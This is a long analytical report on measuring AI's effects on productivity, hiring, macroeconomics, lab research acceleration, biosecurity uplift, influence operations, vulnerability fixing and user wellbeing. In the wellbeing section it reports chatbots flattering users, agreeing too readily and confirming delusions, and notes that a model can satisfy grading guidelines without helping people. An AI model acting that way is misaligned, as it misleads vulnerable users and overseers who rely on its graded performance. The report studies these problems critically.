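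The lower figure is somewhat uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use. The comparison group also shrank, leaving only 36 developers working without AI after the last major model release. METR similarly had trouble finding people willing to work without AI.

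Heavy AI users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. The most productive developers may have used AI more, so AI may not have caused the difference.

People do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI also helped much more in newer code, raising output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. This may partly explain why METR's first group, who worked on mature projects, did so badly with AI.

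The extra code put pressure on the people who check it. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but serious faults can take longer to appear. Its spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month.

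This company had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. They also can't say what the extra code was worth to customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). On those figures, a project that used to make 100 code changes and 10 releases in a given period might now make 280 changes and 13 releases.

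The extra changes may still have some value, for example if they fix faults or make later work easier. But a company that measures only code will overestimate its gains, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it.

### Young workers and hiring

Higher output per worker can reduce employment if a company needs fewer people to do the same work, or increase it if cheaper work brings in more customers. Studies of jobs usually compare occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed.

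*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. For example, if exposed and unexposed occupations each start with 100 young workers, and the exposed ones fall to 90 while the others grow to 111, the gap is 19% but total employment has risen by one.

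*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used payroll records to compare workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same company. A company-wide hiring freeze would affect both, so it couldn't explain the gap between the two groups. But a company might still have cut its junior programmers for a reason unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many during the pandemic.

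In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without reducing headcount if fewer people leave. For example, if a firm usually replaces ten leavers a year, and then only six leave and it hires six, its hiring has fallen by 40% but its size hasn't changed. This hurts people looking for a first job, who aren't counted in any firm's headcount.

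Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak labour market for young people generally. Without this comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the whole decline to AI.

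Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, compared workers by their jobs' observed exposure to AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, and only tentative evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Unemployment is a poor measure of such a slowdown in hiring, because a graduate who can't find work may stay at university and not count as unemployed.

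| Study | Who is compared | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers | Companies correcting earlier over-hiring in the same occupations |
| Banque de France | Hiring of young people in more and less exposed occupations | A downturn that hit exposed industries harder |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring in jobs with more and less exposure | A weak economy hiding a small effect of AI |
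| Massenkoff and McCrory | Workers with high observed exposure and workers with little or none | People leaving the labour force instead of becoming unemployed |

Timing also makes AI's effect on jobs harder to measure. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were beginning to lay people off. The models of early 2023 couldn't do much of a junior programmer's job, so AI is unlikely to have caused any decline in junior programming jobs that began straight away, unless employers were acting on what they expected AI to do.

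Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that young people in exposed jobs have done worse than others, weaker evidence that AI is the reason, and little sign of a general loss of jobs. Better evidence would come from similar companies that adopted AI at different times, with records of how much each used it. He and colleagues had such records for individual developers, but only at one company.

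### Adding it up for the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a simple formula:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. From early experiments, he takes an average reduction in labour costs of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost of each task falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

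Anthropic's estimate is far higher. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. They concluded that Claude cut the time by about 80%. If the whole economy adopted AI at that level over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

Anthropic's estimate is for output per hour of work, while Acemoglu's is for output from a given amount of labour and capital together. If workers receive about 60% of national income, 1.8% a year on Anthropic's measure is roughly 1.1% a year on Acemoglu's, or about 11% over the decade, which is still about 17 times his estimate.

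Two assumptions account for most of the gap, as changing them in Acemoglu's formula shows.

| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 80% instead of 27% | 4.6% | about 43% | 2.0% |
| AI used for every task it could affect | about 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Both changes | about 20% | about 43% | 8.5% |

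How widely companies use AI matters somewhat more than how much time it saves them. Acemoglu's result more than quadruples without the profitability limit and triples with the larger time saving.

Both of Anthropic's assumptions are generous. The conversations don't show how long people spend checking or correcting Claude's work afterward. People also bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the 80% may not apply to the rest of their work. METR's second experiment had the opposite problem, because developers withheld the tasks that suited AI best. METR's first experiment is a reason not to rely on estimated time savings at all, whether from a person or a model.

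But Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The experiments behind his 27% used models from 2023 or earlier, mostly on short tasks such as writing a memo or answering customers. Models have since progressed from helping with such tasks to completing a substantial minority of freelance projects on their own. Tamkin and McCrory also assumed that models would stop improving, which makes their estimate less generous than it appears. A figure between the two estimates is more plausible than either, but the range is so wide that knowing this is only moderately useful.

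Economic statistics for 2026 don't yet settle whether using AI makes workers more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is smaller than the investment itself because much of the spending goes on imports. These gains come from building AI rather than from using it, and spending as much on railways would have produced much the same gains. Furman calls the evidence so far that using AI raises productivity "debatable and not large".

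### Labs as their own subjects

Labs can also measure AI's effects on their own staff. The results matter for safety as well as business, because if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, a lab could cross its capability thresholds sooner than it expects.

In a late 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, respondents told the company that AI had made them 50% more productive, according to O'Reilly. Given the results of METR's first experiment, such self-reports need other evidence to support them. Anthropic also interviewed 53 employees and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts, but transcripts can't show how long the same job would have taken without Claude.

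OpenAI has since published success rates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". A November follow-up reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

An average like this depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers assigned equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If they learned to assign three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the model. The rate could also fall as models improve, if researchers started assigning harder tasks. Repeating a fixed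 set of tasks every few months would separate changes in the models' ability from changes in the tasks researchers choose.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over a working month that comes to around $50,000, roughly 60 times what the company in He and colleagues' study spent per developer on Claude Code. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the computing power its researchers use isn't available to customers or for training.

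In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If this work now took people no time, and they spent the time saved on everything else, the company would finish the same amount of work in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes time, so the real gain from this work would be lower, unless Claude also does useful research that nobody would otherwise have done.

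Even 1.35 would be well short of Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which requires the rate of progress to double. Progress also depends on computing power, which limits how fast experiments run even if an agent designs them faster.

Anthropic's estimate warrants caution because it relies on ratings from its own models. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was accurate on older models but overstated the success of newer ones by a factor of two to three. A similar error would make Claude's share seem to grow faster than it did, but it wouldn't explain all of the growth, since dividing 26% by three still leaves about 9%.

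Labs have reasons both to advertise rapid acceleration and to play it down, as they do with a model's dangers. OpenAI's report is more credible because OpenAI published the 25% figure alongside the 79%. A company interested only in advertising would have left out the 25%.

Outsiders can check a little of this themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers, for signs that people are paying less attention as AI writes more. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that had such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it.

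Public code is a small and unrepresentative part of what a lab produces, and most of the work on new models happens in private. An outside group could get a better measure by choosing a random sample of a lab's research tasks, having people grade the results, and giving some of the same tasks to researchers working without AI. METR has already examined several labs' internal models, so such access is possible. Finding researchers at a frontier lab who are willing to work without AI for a week would be harder.

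## Measuring effects on security and misuse

The effect of a release on security is the difference between what attackers and defenders did and what they would have done without it. Researchers can't measure this by asking criminals to work without AI for a week, as they can with paid programmers. Attackers also hide what they do, so a lab sees only the misuse it catches. If 1,000 people misuse a model every year, and the lab catches 300 of them one year and 600 the next, its count of misuse will double, although only its detection has improved.

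### Uplift trials

An uplift trial avoids this problem by using volunteers. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups, give both groups the same task, and let only one use a model. A large difference in the results probably comes from the model, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology at the time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers,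 so the trial tested their abilities more than their safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The plausible effects of models range from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, the top of that range is a completion rate of about 17% with one.

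Partial progress gives a little more information. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that gap could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

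The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The models in the trial often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, an error that better models may not make. GPT-6 Astra did far better than a strong expert on OpenAI's virology questions, but the 2025 models also did well on biology tests and didn't help their users much in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that part of their difficulty was manual skill. Test scores alone can't show whether newer models would overcome that, so researchers need to repeat the trial with them.

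Repeating the trial takes time. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, after labs had released newer models. The trial also covered only novices, whereas the labs' highest biology thresholds concern help for experts or help developing novel weapons.

A lab deciding whether to release a model would also need a comparison group with access to the best model already available, rather than no model.

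### Reports on malicious users

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) consists of case studies, which show how particular groups work but not how common misuse is or what share of malicious users the company caught.

They also leave out most of what happens outside the lab's own products. OpenAI says that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign whose operators wrote video scripts with ChatGPT and apparently made the videos with another company's model, though OpenAI could not confirm which one. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no lab would have had any record of their use of it.

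A lab could estimate how many malicious campaigns it misses on its own service by comparing two independent detection methods. Suppose its classifiers find 60 campaigns, a later review of conversations finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the campaigns that the review found. If they catch half of all campaigns, there were 120, and both methods missed 40. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless people.

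### How far a campaign spreads

Catching a propaganda campaign doesn't show whether anybody paid attention to it. OpenAI judges this with the Breakout Scale, which has six levels.

| Level | How far the campaign got | Campaign that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | "Stop News", after OpenAI lowered its rating |
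| 3 | Several platforms, with signs of reaching real audiences | A Russian campaign promoting a supposed expert institute, August 2026 |
| 4 | Coverage in mainstream media | An Iranian campaign, October 2026 |
| 5 | Repetition by prominent people | A Russian campaign, October 2026 |
| 6 | A policy response, or action such as violence | |

The two October campaigns were the first that OpenAI had reported as high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026). All five campaigns in an early OpenAI report had scored 2 or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

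*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and they produced much of its published research. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

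The scale measures the reach of a whole campaign, so a high score doesn't mean AI helped much. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it. They could have written those reports themselves. The fake documents are better evidence of uplift, but a skilled forger could have made them without AI.

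Reach is also hard to establish. Some evidence of the October campaigns' success came from the operators' internal reports, and people reporting to their superiors have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore checked the claims and found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

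Outside research can change a rating. OpenAI first rated "Stop News" at level 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. Neither rating measures whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, which would require surveying people who had and hadn't seen it.

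### Project Glasswing: from found to fixed

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview should be judged by how many flaws defenders fixed before attackers had an equally capable model, and whether defenders would have fixed those flaws anyway.

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't say how many of those they had fixed. It reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is one of the most useful because Mozilla found the flaws, fixed them and shipped the new version itself. But it may also have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not account for the whole increase.

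Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software, and it publishes a count at each stage of this work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the stages, and the security site Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures.

| Stage | What it means | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Claude suspects a flaw, and nobody has checked it | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | An outside security firm, or Anthropic itself in a few of the May cases, has checked the flaw and found it real | 1,587 of 1,752 checked, all rated serious by Claude | 6,009 of 6,376 checked, any severity |
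| Reported | The software's maintainers have received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | The maintainers have released a fix since the report | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Users have the fix | No count | No count |

The share of reported flaws with a fix rose from 6% to 12%. The counts don't track one set of flaws through successive stages, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

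Between the two dates, maintainers fixed 532 flaws, or about 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years to fix. If maintainers worked at a steady rate, they had fixed about 420 flaws by the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 and attackers gained a model of similar ability. Those 420 were a small share of the flaws Claude had found, although they may have included some of the most dangerous.

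Fixes were slow mainly because maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had too many reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Anthropic doesn't say how severe these were, so they may have been easier to fix. Still, this suggests that having staff to fix the code matters at least as much as having the best model.

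Anthropic (2026) warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's fixes probably reached most users quickly. But a fix to a small component of a hospital's old software may never reach the hospital.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, took a much harsher view on 9 November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 217 flaws marked fixed out of 37,966 found, and calls this a staggering failure. The review also counted another 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Together with the 217, that makes 5,083, compared with Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports, so the two companies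 nearly agree on the number reported but differ on the number fixed.

VulnCheck took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, while the 629 comes from the summary on the company's dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, treats the 217 as part of the 629. The ledger has lagged behind the dashboard from the start. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found 27 fixes in the ledger in June, although the dashboard had counted 97 in May. Some of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing the technical details.

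VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", but until Anthropic has sent a report, an entry contains only a date and a code that Anthropic can later use to prove what it had found. VulnCheck takes a jump in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The jump doesn't show that, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings.

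Other parts of the criticism are stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but reviewers had seen only 17% of the candidates, and the figure includes real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also overrates severity. In May, reviewers agreed that a flaw was high or critical in only 62% of the cases where Claude had rated it that way.

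Neither Mozilla's nor Anthropic's figures cover all of Glasswing. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Dividing 217 by 37,966 ignores those fixes and compares a delayed count of open-source fixes with a count of unchecked, suspected flaws. Comparing Mozilla's 271 with Anthropic's 629 would be equally misleading, because Mozilla was fixing its own browser, while the 629 covers software that hundreds of other teams maintain.

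None of these counts shows what would have happened without Glasswing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different people increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. If someone else would have reported a flaw a month later, Glasswing brought the fix forward by a month, which is valuable only if an attacker would have exploited the flaw during that month.

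To better judge the effect of early access, Anthropic could compare its April partners with the roughly 150 organisations it admitted in June. If the April group fixed many more serious flaws between April and June, relative to the amount of code they maintain, early access probably helped. The two groups may have differed from the start, so a lottery among qualified applicants would give a fairer comparison next time.

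### More recorded flaws, and a steady share exploited

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November and another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Glasswing accounted for a small part of the increase, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 records, or about 0.5%.

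VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4% while the total number of flaws doubled from 48,150 to 100,222. The number of exploited flaws therefore also doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. The latest figure may be too low, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in October and November.

Google also found an increase, using a much narrower count. Its researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly average rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

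The danger to a defender with limited staff can grow faster than the number of flaws. Suppose 1% of all recorded flaws affect a company whose staff can install 400 fixes a year.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws affecting the company | 482 | 1,002 |
| Of those, flaws that attackers exploit (1.4%) | about 7 | about 14 |
| Share the staff can fix | 83% | 40% |
| Exploited flaws left open, if staff choose fixes at random | about 1 | about 8 |

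The number of exploited flaws doubles, but the number left open rises about sevenfold. A company can do much better by first fixing the flaws that attackers are known to use.

The extra records may describe old flaws that AI has uncovered, in which case software is no worse than before. But publishing a flaw can create danger, because attackers read the announcements too. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers using published flaws sooner, and less to flaws that nobody knew about. Companies may therefore be safer than before if they install fixes promptly, and in more danger if they don't.

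To separate better detection from greater danger, researchers need measurements that don't depend on how hard people are looking.

| What to measure | If only detection has improved | If the danger has grown |
|---|---|---|
| When programmers introduced the newly recorded flaws | Mostly years ago | Increasingly in recent code |
| Attacks on a fixed set of decoy computers | No change | More attacks, or attacks using more different flaws |
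| Time from publishing a flaw to the first attack | No change | Shorter |
| Organisations that attackers break into through software flaws | No change, or fewer | More |

The last row matters most because a flaw used against one company counts the same in the 1.4% figure as one used against 10,000. It is also hard to measure because many victims never report an attack or never learn how the attacker got in.

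The amount of attack code on public websites is a poor measure of how AI affects security. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed 87% as many items of such code as in all of 2025. But *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason for rejecting a code collection is that it contains no working attack. AI-written descriptions and placeholders are more common than real AI-written attacks.

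Low exploitation rates are also ambiguous. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of July, attackers had exploited about 1% of flaws found with AI. They had exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, while a rate of 1.4% would predict about six. VulnCheck considers this a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. But the rate would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Researchers could test both explanations by comparing the flaws credited to Anthropic with equally severe ones in similar software that people found by other means and fixed just as quickly.

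## Measuring effects on users' wellbeing and judgement

Labs have published more about how common distress is among their users and how well their models respond to it than about what causes it. Suppose a man who has barely slept for four days tells a chatbot that his neighbours are reading his thoughts. The lab can count him among its distressed users and grade the reply by checking whether the chatbot avoided agreeing with him and suggested a doctor. Neither measurement shows whether weeks of talking to the chatbot helped bring on his illness, made it easier to bear or had no effect.

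### How common distress is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users around that time, so even a tiny percentage of them is a lot of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
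| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total for signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 if the same people showed them every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week.

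An automated system flags conversations that match OpenAI's written descriptions of each problem. Outside clinicians reviewed those descriptions. The signs are so rare that wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would turn a true rate of 0.07% into a measured rate of about 0.12%. OpenAI gives no error rates for the system and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT harms anyone. If 0.15% of similar people who don't use it also plan suicide in a given week, ChatGPT may have no effect on that rate. A higher rate among users wouldn't prove harm either, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot.

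A newer study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In notes from December 2022 to April 2026, it found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had mostly amplified symptoms, and had triggered them in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

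The Vanderbilt figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, although Bergson and colleagues think the two converge. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned a chatbot in their notes, and many clinicians may never have asked about chatbots. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later had to make less flattering, but chatbots were also becoming more popular, which may explain the timing.

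### Whether the model answers well

OpenAI published its estimates with an update to GPT-5 that was meant to improve its replies to people in distress. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it measured the improvement in three ways:

- In an automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable ones fell by 89%.
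- In real conversations, OpenAI estimates that unacceptable answers fell by 65%.
- Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o.

The clinicians used an older model for comparison, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI's own automated grading showed the largest improvement, and the company used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to satisfy guidelines without becoming equally good at helping people.

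Clinicians agreed with each other on what a good answer was 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. All three measures also assess only the model's reply. To find out whether the update helped the man who hadn't slept, someone would have to check whether he saw a doctor.

### Emotional use: logs and trials

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, looking for cues such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode.

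Even among these heavy users, most rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations, so an average would hide the people most likely to be at risk. Some users became more emotional over the three-month study, but the logs weren't enough to tell whether the model had encouraged this or something had happened in their lives, such as a divorce.

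*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the user's choice). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. On average, they were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

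People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to use it, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose marriage is breaking down may talk to a chatbot more and become lonelier, but might have become just as lonely without it.

The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and they were small. For the same amount of use, people assigned a voice were less lonely than those assigned text, by no more than about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less dependent on the chatbot. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than topics they chose themselves.

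Comparing people with the same amount of use also weakens the randomisation, because the voice affected how long they talked. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ in other ways.

Assigning a topic also makes people have conversations they wouldn't otherwise have. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another 28-day trial with the same nine combinations. In that trial, 43.1% of conversations involved emotional support when people had to discuss personal topics, compared with 9.6% when they could discuss anything. Such support was better only when people chose it, so a trial that assigns emotional conversations may underestimate the benefit to people who seek them out.

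*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a comparison with people not using AI. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a difference that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but showed no significant change in emotional state or broader wellbeing.

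Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An assistant may therefore make people a little lonelier even if they don't use it as a companion, because they have fewer reasons to talk to other people.

The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group were still answering, so the two groups may have been less alike than they were at the start.

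### Beliefs, values and actions

A chatbot can also affect the judgement of someone who isn't distressed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using Anthropic's private analysis method. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

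About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

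Claude tended to agree too readily with what users already suspected, or to be too certain about things it couldn't know, such as what a partner was thinking. It seldom invented the false beliefs itself.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it.

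Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people may not return to tell Claude about their regrets. But the events are so rare that a few conversations flagged by mistake could also make the figures too high. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale, so calling a moderate case severe still counted as close. The study also has no comparison group. Someone who already believed in a plot might have become just as certain by talking to a friend or reading a forum instead.

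In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

Users' approval is a poor warning sign because people don't complain about a belief they don't realize is false. Some of the approval may also be deserved. For example, a person who asks for a complete draft of a difficult letter to his brother may be right to be pleased with it.

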